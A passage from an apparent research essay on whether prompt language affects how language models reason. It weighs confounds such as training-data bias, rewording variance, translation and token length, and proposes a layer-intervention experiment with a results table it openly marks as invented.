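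Even if these differences are robust, training text could explain them without grammar. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes a study in Nature that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, a difference that Chinese syntax is unlikely to explain.

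A comparison between languages also needs a baseline for how much rewording within one language changes a model's answers. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) made 26 versions of each of 550 sentences, changing details such as "I" to "she" or "they", or singular to plural. These changes shifted how models from six families judged fairness. A different judgement in Chinese may therefore come from the change in wording rather than from the language.

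A few studies are relevant to grammatical gender, and their results are mixed. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) used Hindi and German prompts to test how models respond to users' factual errors, and found nearly the same results with all-masculine and all-feminine forms. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), Llama 3's job recommendations were more balanced by gender and nationality in Spanish than in English or German, even though Spanish marks gender more often than English.

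*Beyond Content* (2025) did find a substantial effect, but in models that generate images. Grammatically feminine words usually produced pictures with more women than gender-neutral prompts did, though sometimes with fewer. A picture of a person normally has to show a man or a woman, so the model may be using grammar as a hint when the prompt doesn't specify which. Here grammar influenced what the pictures showed, which is quite different from influencing reasoning. None of these studies tests evidentiality.

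### Other explanations for a difference

Translation can change the correct answer. Japanese annotators had relabelled the Japanese sentence pairs that Ramos Fernandez used, and 13.4% of their labels differed from the English ones. Scoring the Japanese answers against the English labels could therefore have produced a sizeable language gap even for a model that made no mistakes.

Translations also differ in length. In the same dataset, the first sentence of each pair averaged 10.3 tokens in English and about 12 in Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. That difference is small, but when a language's text splits into many more tokens, the model has to process and generate longer sequences, which creates more opportunities for errors.

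The amount of training text is harder to rule out because it varies with almost everything else. Tiny Aya Global, the other model in Ramos Fernandez's study, offers a partial control, since Spanish, Dutch and Japanese each made up 1.6% to 1.8% of its training data. Probes trained on one language still transferred less well to and from Japanese than among the other languages. So something besides the amount of text matters, perhaps script or grammar, though Spanish and Dutch could also have benefited from their similarity to English, which made up 13.8% of the data.

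### An experiment to separate the causes

A suitable experiment could use 1,000 logic problems about invented objects, so that cultural knowledge doesn't help, with single letters as answers. Half would be written in Hindi and translated into French, and half the other way round, with bilingual readers checking both versions. The experimenter would then count how often the model picks different letters for the two versions of a problem. The last column contains invented results:

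| Versions compared | Written reasoning | Middle layers | Different letters |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hindi and French | In the problem's language | Unchanged | 18% |
| Hindi and French | In English | Unchanged | 10% |
| Hindi and French | In English | Language signal removed | 6% |
| Hindi and French | In English | Random change of the same size | 10% |
| Hindi and reworded Hindi | In English | Unchanged | 5% |

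With these results, the language of the written reasoning would account for about 8 of the 18 points, and the language signal for about 4 more. The remaining 6 points are close to the difference that rewording causes within Hindi. A 4-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, since the standard error with 1,000 problems is about 1.2 points.

The removal would have to cover every token and every middle layer, using directions found on other problems, and the experimenter should train a new classifier to check that the removal worked. The experimenter should also measure accuracy, because a model that always answers "A" would give the same answer in every language.

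If removing the signal left the disagreement at 10%, the other explanations would become more likely. If translation errors were the cause, the model should do worse in Hindi on the half of the problems originally written in French, and worse in French on the half originally written in Hindi. If token counts were the cause, disagreement should be most common on the problems whose two versions differ most in length, and padding the shorter version with harmless words would test this. To test whether the amount of training text explains the disagreement, the experimenter could repeat the comparison with two languages that have equal shares of a model's training data.

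Even if the model reasons in English about both problems, its reasoning could differ because it might misread the Hindi problem and write down the wrong steps. In a stricter version, the experimenter would insert the same English reasoning steps after both problems, stopping just before the conclusion. If the signal still mattered with identical steps, it would be affecting the final inference. If it mattered only when the model wrote its own steps, it would be affecting how the model sets up the problem.

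The experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of the language signal from the effect of what the training text said. A Chinese signal in the middle layers could make a model draw on what it learned from Chinese state media. Removing the signal would then make its answers less favourable to Beijing, even though the media caused the bias. One check would be to ask the question in English and add that the answer should reflect what Chinese newspapers report. If the model then gave the same answers as it does in Chinese, the signal would probably be acting as a cue to draw on certain training text, and the structure of Chinese need not play any part.
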